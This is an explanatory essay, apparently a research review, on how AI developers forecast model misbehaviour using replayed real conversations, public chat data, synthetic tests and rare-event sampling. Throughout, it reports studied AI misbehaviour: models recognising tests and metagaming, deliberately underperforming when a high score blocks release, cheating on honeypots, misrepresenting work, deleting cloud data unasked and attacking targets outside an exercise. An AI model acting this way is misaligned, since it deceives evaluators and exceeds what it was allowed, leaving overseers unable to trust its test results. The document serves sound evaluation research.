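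Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to simulate the tools. When the agent tries to read a file or run a command, the simulator generates a plausible output. They tested this on about 120,000 Codex tasks from OpenAI employees, using GPT-5.5 to replay work that GPT-5.4 had originally done.

To measure realism, the researchers showed another model, based on GPT-5.4, the shared opening of a task and two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the simulated ending half the time, so a rate of 50% is parity.

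With a basic simulator, the judge chose the simulated ending only 11.6% of the time. The figure rose to 49.5% when the researchers gave the simulator four kinds of help. It had access to the original conversation, so it could return the same result when the new model made the same call, including failures such as a lost connection. It could run commands in a copy of the code as it stood at the time. It could also look up examples of real tool calls and their results, and it had read-only access to network services.

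Parity was measured with only one judge, and a more capable model might still notice differences. The researchers improved the simulator and the judge's instructions in turn over eight rounds, which guards against an easily fooled judge. A simulated tool result can also look realistic but be wrong. Better evidence for the simulator is that when GPT-5.4's tasks were replayed with GPT-5.4 itself, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in the real traffic.

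The original conversation helps the simulator less when the new model acts differently from the old one. If GPT-5.5 opens a file that GPT-5.4 never touched, the simulator can use the copied code, but if GPT-5.5 queries an outside service in a new way, the simulator may have to guess the response. New behaviour will often involve actions the old model didn't take, so the simulation may be least reliable in the cases that interest a safety tester most.

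### Forecasts in later releases

OpenAI used replay for system cards before it published the full study. In the GPT-5.5 card, from April 2026, OpenAI called the method "still experimental" and warned of significant biases. The replay suggested that GPT-5.5 would fabricate facts more often than GPT-5.4, but OpenAI thought this might be a false alarm caused by the removal of personal details from the conversations. The blogger thezvi objected in *GPT 5.5* that a developer without time to investigate a flaw in its test should assume the worst until it has done so. That seems right for a release decision, since a developer could otherwise explain away any unwelcome forecast.

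By July, OpenAI considered the method better validated, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) presented the results as forecasts. To forecast changes, OpenAI compared replays of both models, rather than comparing a replay of the new model with the old model's real traffic. This works as long as the replay distorts both models' behaviour by about the same factor. For example, if the replay halves every rate, a real rise from 20 to 30 cases appears as a rise from 10 to 15, which is still a 50% increase.

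On this basis, OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, would produce disallowed sexual content about 40% more often than GPT-5.5 (0.07% of replies, up from 0.05%) and misrepresent its work about 30% less often. OpenAI counted changes as significant at p < 0.1 without correcting for the number of comparisons, so up to one in ten comparisons could appear significant by chance even if nothing had changed.

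OpenAI also measured how faithful the replay was by replaying GPT-5.5 on that model's own traffic. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. But OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the pipeline too much since making them. This is a serious gap, since checking forecasts against outcomes would show whether the method works. A developer could avoid the problem by running the old graders alongside the new ones for one release.

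A looser check covered coding agents. The replay suggested that seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, would be more frequent with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5. OpenAI's monitoring of its employees' real use then found increases of similar size.

In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported replays of 54,218 internal Codex tasks. Astra's replies received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a difference too large to attribute to chance. But Astra received more flags for searching for credentials. Its reasoning also referred more often to being tested than Sol's did, though the gap in serious flags was about the same after OpenAI excluded tasks with such references.

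The tasks were not a random sample of coding work, because OpenAI could use only those that involved at least one tool call and whose files it could reconstruct. The simulated endings passed as real 42.6% of the time; the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol had been 42%. Both are lower than the earlier 49.5%, but the judge was now GPT-5.6 Sol, which may be better at detecting simulations. OpenAI treats these results as evidence about its own internal use rather than as a forecast for customers.

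An August update to GPT-5.6 shows why a developer might want evidence from real use as well as constructed tests. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), simulated users pushed the model towards unsafe replies about self-harm, and 90.1% of its replies were safe, compared with 96.7% for the model it was replacing. But when OpenAI tried the new model with real users, it saw no increase in bad replies about self-harm, and it said it would investigate the disparity. Both results could be correct if the new model handles determined pressure worse than the old one but handles ordinary conversations equally well.

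### A public substitute for private traffic

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can replay those in the WildChat dataset. This data is natural, but its age has made it unrepresentative of current use. The conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, when people were talking to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and about two-thirds of those in Sheahan and Carroll's sample have at most two user messages.

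Williams and colleagues replayed the last step of 100,000 WildChat conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Their forecasts of misbehaviour rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private traffic. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would show a given fault less often, they were right 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but hardly accurate enough for a regulator to base a decision on.

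In their companion study, Sheahan and Carroll compared WildChat forecasts with production rates for five OpenAI models. The correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. They call the forecasts surprisingly accurate, but a forecast of 100 in 100,000 would fall within that range even if the real rate were 10. WildChat forecasts are usually useful for telling common faults from very rare ones, but much less useful for detecting a 50% rise in a fault's rate.

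GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking at a similar rate on the old WildChat conversations and in real deployment, even though WildChat's contributors could not have seen this behaviour in the models of the time. Some faults evidently come from the model itself and appear across a wide range of ordinary requests, so the exact choice of test conversations matters less for them.

Forecasts based on WildChat were least accurate for faults connected with tools and longer tasks. Sheahan and Carroll put six faults in this group, including lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work, and report that the errors were about 37 times as large as for the other faults. This can't be the typical difference, because they also report an average error of 3.6 times across all the misleading behaviours, including these six. The two figures must average the errors differently, and a few very inaccurate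 forecasts probably account for much of the 37. It still makes sense that the errors were larger for this group, because WildChat contains few conversations involving tools or longer tasks.

Another difficulty for outsiders is that companies rarely publish their models' full reasoning. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the graders, the average error for misleading behaviours on WildChat rose from 2.5 to 3.1 times, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that the error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled. A grader who can't see the reasoning can hardly tell whether the model had doubts that it left out of its answer.

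### Agreement with a synthetic test

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four AI companies. They collected the models' replies to 10,000 prompts and asked GPT-5.4 Thinking whether each reply contained anything it considered misaligned. They then ranked the models by how often GPT-5.4 Thinking flagged their replies.

They compared this ranking with published results from Petri, a testing tool developed at Anthropic. Petri's conversations are entirely synthetic, run over many turns, and are designed to provoke serious misbehaviour, such as deceiving people or undermining human oversight. If constructed inputs were a poor guide to behaviour on natural ones, the two rankings should have differed a good deal.

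The two rankings were almost identical. Across the eleven models that appeared in both, the rank correlation was 0.973, and 53 of the 55 pairs of models were in the same order.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement between Petri and WildChat. The first is that models may have a general tendency to behave well or badly, which shows up both in everyday chats and under pressure. The second, which they consider more cautious, is that Petri's overall score mostly reflects common faults, such as making things up or going along with a request too readily. If so, Petri and WildChat agree because they largely measure these same faults, and their agreement is weak evidence about rare and serious ones.

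The second explanation requires fewer assumptions. A model that deceives its overseers in one conversation in a million would not stand out in 10,000 WildChat replies, so the ranking must reflect something more common. The first explanation could still be right if the common faults and the rare ones have the same causes, but the ranking doesn't test that.

Either way, the result counts against a strong form of the analogy with neuroscience, in which constructed tests reveal little about behaviour on natural inputs. Petri's inputs were highly artificial, yet the models ranked in nearly the same order on them as on real messages. In the earlier example of two imaginary models, the one that was safer under attack was less safe in ordinary use. Such reversals seem to have been rare among these eleven models.

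The figure of 0.973 deserves some caution, because scores in both sets of results followed a similar trend over time. Any two tests on which newer models do better will both rank newer models above older ones, even if the tests have nothing else in common. A fairer comparison would use models released at about the same time. Sheahan and Carroll also had to infer the identity of some models on the published Petri chart from their release dates, because those points had no labels.

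They also worry that an OpenAI judge may have favoured OpenAI models. Using the company's older o3 model as the judge produced almost the same order, but o3 might share the bias. The agreement with Petri is more reassuring. Researchers at a rival company produced Petri's results, and the rankings would have diverged if each company's test had strongly favoured its own models.

A synthetic test can also rank models correctly while getting their failure rates wrong. Three models that fail 30%, 20% and 10% of the time on the test could fail 0.3%, 0.2% and 0.1% of the time with real users. Similarly, in V1 experiments, a cell's responses to gratings usually identified its preferred orientation but predicted its firing in natural scenes poorly.

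Agreement on an overall score also doesn't guarantee agreement on particular faults. When Sheahan and Carroll ranked OpenAI's models separately for each fault, the WildChat and production rankings had an average correlation of only 0.57. By these figures, WildChat matched production on individual faults less closely than it matched Petri on the overall score, even though the WildChat and production conversations were both natural. A company choosing a model for a mental health service, for instance, would need the ranking for the faults that matter there.

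Sheahan and Carroll would welcome work to separate their two explanations. One way would be to rank the models again using only Petri's results for deception, sabotage and similar behaviour. If that ranking still matched the WildChat ranking among models of the same age, the case for a general tendency would be much stronger.

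## When a model recognises that it is being tested

A neuron's response to a tone can depend on the sounds that came before, but not on why the experimenter is playing the tone. Language models have learned from text that includes many descriptions of AI tests, so a model can infer that a prompt is a test, guess what the tester is looking for, and act on the guess.

The closer parallel is with people, who may behave differently when they know someone is watching (the Hawthorne effect). Participants in psychology experiments also guess what a study is about and sometimes change their behaviour to fit their guess.

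A model that recognises tests still applies one fixed rule to different inputs, but a tiny difference between two inputs, such as an odd file name, can have a large effect on its output. A tester could match real use on topic, length and wording and still get a misleading result because one detail reveals that the input is a test.

### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

Researchers use "evaluation awareness" for several things that are worth separating:

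1. The model can tell a test from real use when someone asks it to.
2. The model mentions, unprompted, that it may be in a test.
3. The model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it, which researchers call metagaming.
4. The model behaves differently as a result.

None of these guarantees the next. *EvalDetectBench* measures only whether models can tell tests from real use, and warns that they may recognise tests more often than they mention them unprompted. Models that answer without first writing out their reasoning mention being tested less than 1% of the time, but this doesn't show that they fail to notice.

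A model's internal activity may also differ between tests and real use without the model using the difference. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on six models, and in each one the best probe scored above 0.7, meaning it would rank a test prompt as more test-like than a deployment prompt over 70% of the time. A probe might do this from formatting alone, just as a probe for dangerous requests might detect bluntness instead.

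In a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude models often raised the possibility that they were being tested, carried on with the task, and later reasoned as if the situation were real.

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) take the word "metagaming" from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. A model can metagame without deciding whether it is in a test. For example, it might follow an instruction only because a monitor could catch it disobeying, and that reasoning would be worrying in real use too. A model can also metagame and be wrong about what the grader wants. In the five tests they examined, nearly every sample in which the model said it was in an alignment test also counted as metagaming.

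Metagaming need not change what the model does. In one of those tests, a model answers a private survey about the powers it would like and then must give a safety board a copy of its answers. As training went on, an OpenAI model reasoned more about who might be checking, but it misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured. This seems right, because two developers could both report "evaluation awareness" and mean different things.

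### Measurements on GPT-5.2

In an influential early study, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models finished transcripts and asked whether each came from a test. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), leading models did better than chance, but the best did worse than a simple human baseline.

Williams and colleagues later measured recognition, unprompted mentions and metagaming in OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They collected its transcripts from real ChatGPT conversations, replayed conversations and conventional tests. The conventional tests included capability tests in mathematics and programming, and alignment tests, which check whether a model will deceive people or cheat. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified each transcript as a test or real use. Other copies searched the model's reasoning for metagaming and for statements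 that it was in an alignment test.

| Measure | Conventional tests | Production conversations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Detector labels the transcript a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Model says it is in an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
| Model metagames | 61.9–76.0% | 0.12% |

The detection figures cover all the conventional tests, while the other test figures cover only the alignment tests. Williams and colleagues found no statements about alignment testing in the capability tests. Metagaming was as low as 0.84% in one group of conventional tests, still seven times the production rate.

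The detector mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. It also had an easier job than the model taking the test, because it saw the whole transcript and was asked a direct question, while the model started with only the opening and had a task to do. The detection rate therefore measures how recognisable the tests are, and probably overstates how often GPT-5.2 recognised them while working.

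For replayed conversations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the production rates. Even at 2.6 times the production rate, the model would say it was in an alignment test in about 0.05% of replays, far below the lowest rate for the alignment tests. When the model voiced awareness in an alignment test, the monitors also judged more often that this awareness had affected its decisions.

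A model that behaved its best whenever a conversation looked like a test to it would also do so with some real users, because a few real conversations look like tests. But conventional tests would almost never show how it behaved in other conversations.

### Metagaming during training

Schoen and Nitishinskaya tracked metagaming in o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, during a stage of reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful outputs) that came before any safety training. The share of alignment-test samples in which o3 said it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage included no alignment tasks. On capability tests, the share stayed at zero, but metagaming rose on both kinds of test.

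The model's reasoning also got longer in some tests, which could have produced more remarks of every kind. But in one test, where the model has to record measurements that break a limit, metagaming rose steadily while its reasoning stayed about the same length.

Incentives seem to matter more. Another test has two versions. In one, the model is told that developers will not release it if it scores above a certain threshold, and in the other, that they will not release it if it scores below the threshold. Reasoning about the evaluation increased over training only in the version where a high score would block release. An experimenter who used only the other version would have missed the increase.

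Later training, including safety training, had mixed effects. In the measurements test, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a test with an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In the test about blocked release, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

The large fall may be good news, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model now behaves well for the intended reasons or has stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. They also caution against training directly on the written reasoning, because this could teach a model to avoid detection. A developer who did so would lose the evidence needed to check whether the training had worked.

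### Recognition can make a model look safer or worse

The direction of the error depends on what the model does when it recognises a test. Let a be the share of test samples the model recognises as tests, and b the share of real conversations it mistakes for tests. Let f<sub>r</sub> be its failure rate when it believes it is in a test, and f<sub>u</sub> its failure rate otherwise. If the test and real use are alike in every other way, then

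test failure rate − real failure rate = (a − b)(f<sub>r</sub> − f<sub>u</sub>)

Suppose a model recognises half of the test samples, never mistakes real use for a test, and fails 10% of the time when it does not detect a test. Its failure rate in real use is therefore 10%. If it fails 2% of the time on the samples it recognises, the measured failure rate is 6%, and the model looks safer than it is. If it fails 18% of the time on those samples, the measured rate is 14%, and the model looks less safe than it is.

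To find f<sub>u</sub>, it's better to change the model's belief about whether it is being tested while keeping the task the same. Discarding the samples in which the model mentions a test isn't enough, because the model may have recognised a test without mentioning it, and the remaining samples may contain easier or less suspicious tasks.

The blogger peralice (2026) ran a quick and tentative experiment of this kind in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, using a honeypot, a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. Adding a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line barely changed the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which fell from 57% to 53%.

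Fable 5.2 also cheated very little on most of the other honeypots, but it exploited weaknesses in a programming benchmark that nobody had built as a trap. It may have become better at avoiding recognisable traps without becoming equally honest elsewhere, though one honeypot and one ordinary task are not enough to settle whether it has.

*Xeno-Interpretability* describes earlier experiments in which models took fewer covert actions when their reasoning mentioned a test, and removing such reasoning could increase them.

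There is also good evidence for the opposite, less intuitive error, in which a test makes a model look worse than it is in production. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions during long tasks, in tests and in similar situations in production. All six did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often named the wrong purpose for the test.

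Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models about the test. Telling a model only that it was being tested had no significant effect. Telling it the correct purpose of the test substantially raised its success rate, and telling it a wrong purpose substantially lowered it. Suppose a test checks whether an agent will stop at an access warning. An agent that believes the test measures persistence may look for a way around the warning, although it would have stopped when working for a real user.

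The experiment is stronger evidence than the comparison with production, because testers tend to write hard cases, and "comparable" situations may still differ in difficulty. It also suggests a reason one added line changed Fable 5.2's behaviour so much. The line mentioned a benchmark of agent behaviour, so it revealed the test and hinted at its purpose. But the models were different too, and Fable 5.1 got the same hint.

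A model may also behave badly because it thinks nothing is at stake. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, AISI gave the model difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulated environment. In 60 of 499 runs, the model attacked simulated targets outside the exercise. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

Astra often reasoned that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified errors in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that the targets are fake, the test exaggerates the danger. But OpenAI notes that in past security incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their limits. A model that attacks only targets it believes are fake could therefore still attack real ones.

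Recognising a test can also distort a model's capability scores. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that the model recognised a web-search benchmark and obtained its answers.

### Figures from newer models

Test awareness was already limiting what developers could report in 2025. Anthropic said it withheld full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime (quoted in Willison, 2025). The model often generated text saying it was in a test, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in a real emergency.

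Several later models show more awareness of being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra voiced this awareness in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra did so in 50.6% of samples. Apollo therefore concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

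According to Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026), Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models in a few months.

Anthropic's newer measure uses evidence from the model's internal activity as well as its words. An AI judge scores each test transcript, and a score of 6 out of 10 or more means that awareness of the test influenced a concrete choice. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

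As cheema complains, these figures don't show whether the choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. In the equation above, they provide some information about a but almost none about f<sub>r</sub> − f<sub>u</sub>. Anthropic did describe the effect on Claude Sonnet 5's behaviour as modest so far, although the model mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models had.

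Models can show evaluation awareness even on tasks replayed from real use. In OpenAI's replay of internal coding work, Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The replay may have looked artificial to Astra, or Astra may raise the possibility of a test more often in every setting. Comparison with the original traffic can't separate these explanations, because that traffic came from a mix of other models. Measuring Astra's rate in its own real traffic would help, since a similarly high rate there would suggest that the difference comes from the model rather than the replay.

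### Realism is different from representativeness

A test input is realistic if the model can't tell it from an input in real use. Making inputs more realistic doesn't automatically make the test set more representative of real use, or vice versa.

OpenAI's Challenging Prompts are realistic because real users sent them, but they are unrepresentative because each one had already caused trouble. OpenAI's early replays of coding sessions were more representative, as OpenAI drew the tasks at random from employees' work, but they were less realistic. With the basic tool simulator, a judge could usually tell the simulated ending from the real one.

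In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) separated two sources of unrealism, the task and the test environment. They started with records of AISI staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They had a model summarise each task, then ran the same tasks in a test environment built on Petri, where another model plays the user and the tools. If a model could tell these transcripts from the originals, the environment must have been the reason, because the tasks were the same.

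Three Claude models looked at pairs of transcripts and tried to pick the one from the test. Most did worse than chance, and the best, a preview of Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. So the test environment was fairly convincing, at least for these models and this one organisation's coding work.

Souly and colleagues then used the same environment for scenarios that gave a model a chance to sabotage AI safety research. The models could now identify the tests much more reliably, often because the situations were unusually sensitive and the stakes were high. With reasoning turned on, the Opus 4.5 preview mentioned the possibility of a test unprompted in 17.1% of cases, and Sonnet 4.5 in 36.3%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the researchers couldn't read its reasoning.

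The test environment also affects these figures. The model running a test can rewind the conversation and try another approach, and it often does so when the tested model says it suspects a test. The final version of a conversation will therefore contain fewer mentions of a test than the earlier attempts. To account for this, Souly and colleagues report results for the last version, for any version and for the average across versions.

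They found no confirmed sabotage, but acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when confident nobody would catch it. They also argue that suspicion may do less harm to a test when it is caused by the task itself than by a clumsy environment. If a real request to retrain an AI model would make Claude equally suspicious, its behaviour in the test is still a reasonable guide to what it would do in deployment. This is a good argument for using tasks that could plausibly arise in deployment, but it doesn't cover clues that appear only in the test.

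A tester shouldn't always try to remove whatever makes a scenario recognisable as a test. Souly and colleagues could probably have made their sabotage scenarios less suspicious by lowering the stakes, but the scenarios would then no longer have tested what a model does when the stakes are high.

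## How natural and constructed inputs can be combined in evaluation

Testers can use constructed inputs to choose the stakes and change one feature at a time, and natural inputs to see what users send and how often. Neuroscientists also need both kinds, and at least four of their methods for combining them apply to AI evaluation.

### Using real conversations as the final exam

Rust and Movshon argued that neuroscientists should build models with artificial stimuli and then test them on natural ones. An AI tester can similarly run constructed tests, use the results to forecast how often the model will fail in real use, publish the forecast, and score it against conversations recorded after release.

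The results need converting because models fail far more often on safety tests than in real use. On OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, GPT-5.4 gave unsafe replies to 21% of the harassment prompts, but its real rate was about 63 per 100,000 replies. Williams and colleagues used three earlier models to estimate how the two rates are related. For each kind of fault, they fitted

log q = α log x + β

where x is the failure rate on the test, q is the rate in real use, and α and β are constants. Putting in the new model's x gives a forecast of its q. For harassment, the published figures give a forecast of about 48 per 100,000. That is closer than the 36.5 forecast by replaying real conversations, although the replay did better in six of the nine categories. The same conversion would work for handwritten prompts.

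This method is weak because it has so little data. A line with two unknown constants will often pass close to three points by chance. No model failed the extremism test, so there was no trend to fit. Each new release adds a point, but the older points help only if the test, the graders and the users stay much the same.

Users may change over time. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that past conversations alone can't determine what users will send next, because that also depends on the model's replies, the interface and how people work. Testers who base a forecast on past conversations should therefore state which users it covers and why they expect those users to behave as before.

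The tester should also fix the scoring rules in advance. Williams and colleagues chose the period from 7 to 21 days after release beforehand, so they could not pick a favourable week afterwards. For agents, the score should cover more than whether the task got done. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) points out that an agent can do a task capably while taking unacceptable risks, which only a record of its steps would reveal.

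Testers also can't check a forecast until after release, when users have already encountered the failures. A good record of past forecasts is a reason to trust the next one, but testers still need to look for severe failures before release.

### Changing one feature of a real conversation

Norman-Haignere and McDermott used matched sounds to separate features that occur together in natural sounds, and vision researchers have done the same with textures. In *Contextual modulation of sensitivity to naturalistic image structure in macaque V2* (2018), Ziemba, Freeman and colleagues made two synthetic versions of each texture photograph. Both had the same amount of contrast at each orientation and stripe width, but only one kept the photograph's more complex regularities, such as how edges continue from one place to the next.

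On average, V1 cells fire equally for both versions. Most of the 42 cells that Ziemba and colleagues recorded in V2, the next visual area, fired more for the more natural one, by an amount that depended on the size of the patch. The difference between the two responses, divided by their sum, averaged 0.08 for patches that just filled the receptive field and 0.18 for the largest patches. A cell with those values would fire about 17% more for the more natural version when the patch just filled its receptive field and 44% more when the patch was largest. So even a well-matched comparison measures a feature's effect only in the setting tested.

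An AI tester can take a real conversation, change only one feature, and compare the model's replies. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues did this at OpenAI with the user's name, which ChatGPT can store and use in later chats, in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024). They generated replies to the same real message under different names and used a language model to judge whether each pair of replies reinforced a harmful stereotype, for instance by advising Mary to become a nurse and John to become a doctor.

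Replies vary from one run to the next, so some pairs will look biased by chance. Eloundou and colleagues therefore also counted pairs that went against the stereotype and used the difference between the two rates. For gender, the rate of harmful stereotypes was below 0.1% across random English prompts. But when users asked for a story, the rate for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo was above 2%. Using real prompts showed both how large the problem was for one task and how little that task contributed to the average.

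The method has several limits:

- Like deployment simulation, it works for only one reply at a time.
- A name is only part of what distinguishes one group of users from another. People also differ in what they ask about and how they write, and swapping names misses any bias that depends on those differences.
- The effect can depend on small details. One user asked for five projects, using an abbreviation that could refer to education or engineering. ChatGPT's choice between the two varied with the user's name, but the difference disappeared when the researchers changed "5" to "some".

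Other features are harder than a name to change in isolation. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) removes signs of what the user wants to hear and has a grader rate how much the substance of the reply changes, ignoring tone and length. The grader does not judge what caused the change, because a comparison across many conversations better separates real effects from chance. But a user who writes "I spent a year on this novel" hints at the answer they want and also gives the model a fact about the novel. If an edit removes both, the comparison can't show which one affected the reply.

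### Letting a model of the system propose inputs

Experimenters can also use a model of a neuron to search for informative stimuli. In *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most*, Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019) showed 5,000 natural images to each of five mice while recording more than 2,000 cells per mouse in V1. Overnight, they trained a neural network to predict the responses, then used it to create an image that should excite each chosen cell most strongly. Over the following days, they completed what they call an inception loop by showing these images to the mice while recording from the same cells.

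The images often contained corners, checkerboards and curves instead of the simple striped patches expected from textbook accounts of V1. In one mouse, 131 of 150 cells responded more strongly to their own image than to the best striped patch, and the difference was statistically significant for 93 of them.

Walker and colleagues then searched 5,000 new natural images for the patch that should excite each cell most. These patches looked much like the synthetic images, which suggests that the cells' preferred features are common in natural scenes. Still, 114 of the 150 cells responded more strongly to the synthetic image. By the network's predictions, only 0.04% of the natural images would produce more than three quarters of the response to the synthetic one.

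In a similar loop for AI, a tester would first train a program on graded conversations to predict which inputs make the model fail. The tester would then use the program to find or write inputs with a high predicted risk of failure, run them on the real model, and search production traffic for similar messages.

Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) used part of this approach in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* to compare nine older language models, including GPT-2. They asked 100 people which of two sentences they would be more likely to encounter, and checked how often each model agreed. When the pairs were random sentences from Reddit, the models mostly chose the same sentence and did not differ significantly in how well they matched people.

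The researchers then searched for pairs on which two models disagreed. These pairs revealed clear differences between the models, even though people had written all the sentences. A random sample of natural inputs can therefore be representative but useless for choosing between two models. Changing words to increase the disagreement separated the models further and exposed a fault they all shared, which was that they rated some altered sentences as at least as likely as the originals when people tended to prefer the originals.

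The main risk is that the predictor is wrong about unusual inputs. Walker and colleagues warn that neural networks may not work well on data unlike their training data, so experimenters have to check the predictions on real cells. The team also chose cells that responded reliably and that their models predicted fairly well, so the loop may work less well for other cells. AI testers can check predictions more easily, because they can run thousands of proposed inputs on the real model.

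A successful search also does not show how often a failure will occur, so the final comparison with natural inputs matters, and it may need a large collection. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* compares synthetic images for cells in V4 with the most and least exciting of 1.2 million natural images. If nothing in a large sample of traffic resembles a failing prompt, ordinary users are unlikely to trigger the failure often, though an attacker still could.

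### Sampling risky conversations more often

Neuroscientists can show a rare stimulus more often than it occurs in nature and correct for this afterwards, as in the earlier example of the two eyes. An AI tester can do the same by dividing conversations into groups, called strata, sampling the risky group heavily, and weighting each group's failure rate by its share of real use.

Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves a risky context, such as a user in crisis, and the model fails in 10% of those conversations and never in others. Its overall failure rate is then 0.001 × 0.1, or 0.01%. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would contain, on average, ten risky ones and one failure, with a 37% chance of no failures.

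If the tester draws 5,000 conversations from each group instead, the expected number of failures is 500. The raw failure rate of 5% is 500 times too high, but reweighting corrects it:

0.001 × (500/5,000) + 0.999 × (0/5,000) = 0.0001

This is the right answer, 0.01%. The typical relative error is √(0.9/500), or about 4%. A random sample would need about 5.6 million conversations to be as precise.

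However, the 4% is correct only if all the failures occur in risky conversations. Finding no failures among 5,000 ordinary conversations shows, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate there is below about 3/5,000, or 0.06%, which is six times the estimated overall rate. The table compares three ways of choosing 10,000 conversations.

| Sample | Expected failures | Relative error, if only risky conversations fail | Upper limit for ordinary conversations, if none fail |
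|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random | 1 | 100% | 0.03% |
| 1,000 risky, 9,000 ordinary | 100 | 9% | 0.03% |
| 5,000 risky, 5,000 ordinary | 500 | 4% | 0.06% |

In this example, the middle option looks best because it measures the risky group well enough for most decisions and loses little information about the rest.

To find 5,000 risky conversations, the tester also has to sort through about five million, which would take a program that makes some mistakes. If the program missed half of the risky conversations, they would be left in the ordinary group, where a sample of 5,000 would contain only two or three of them and usually no failures. The tester would then report about half the true failure rate, and the apparent error would still be only a few per cent.

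*Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) compares 13 ways of choosing test cases for 17 models that classify computer code, for example by whether it contains a security flaw. Statistical sampling methods made the accuracy estimates more robust, but the results varied widely between tasks and models. Choosing cases where the model was uncertain helped find failures early, while measures based on the model's internal activity were more reliable for estimating accuracy, so a tester may need a different sample for each purpose.

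#### Rare replies to the same message

Even when it is given the same message each time, a model may fail only occasionally. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested five fairly small open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave one reply to each, always choosing the most likely next word, but 74% harmfully at least once when it gave 10,000 varied replies to each.

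Generating 10,000 replies to every message is expensive, so Angell and colleagues altered the model's internal activity to make harmful replies more common. They then multiplied each harmful reply by

probability under the real model / probability under the altered model

Suppose a harmful reply has a probability of 20% under the altered model and 0.01% under the real one. It will appear about 100 times in 500 samples from the altered model, and each appearance counts as 0.01%/20%, or 0.0005. The estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500, or 0.01%. With this method, Angell and colleagues could estimate failure rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also found that harmless-looking rewrites of a request could change the rate by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording may be badly wrong for another.

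The altered model may also fail in different ways from the real one. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) warns that reweighting can miss failures that the altered model rarely produces. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by sampling only from the original model and putting more effort into partly written replies that seem to be heading towards a failure. This works only if the model's internal activity shows early signs of the failure, and it requires access to that activity, which outsiders usually don't have for commercial models.

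### What real conversations can't show

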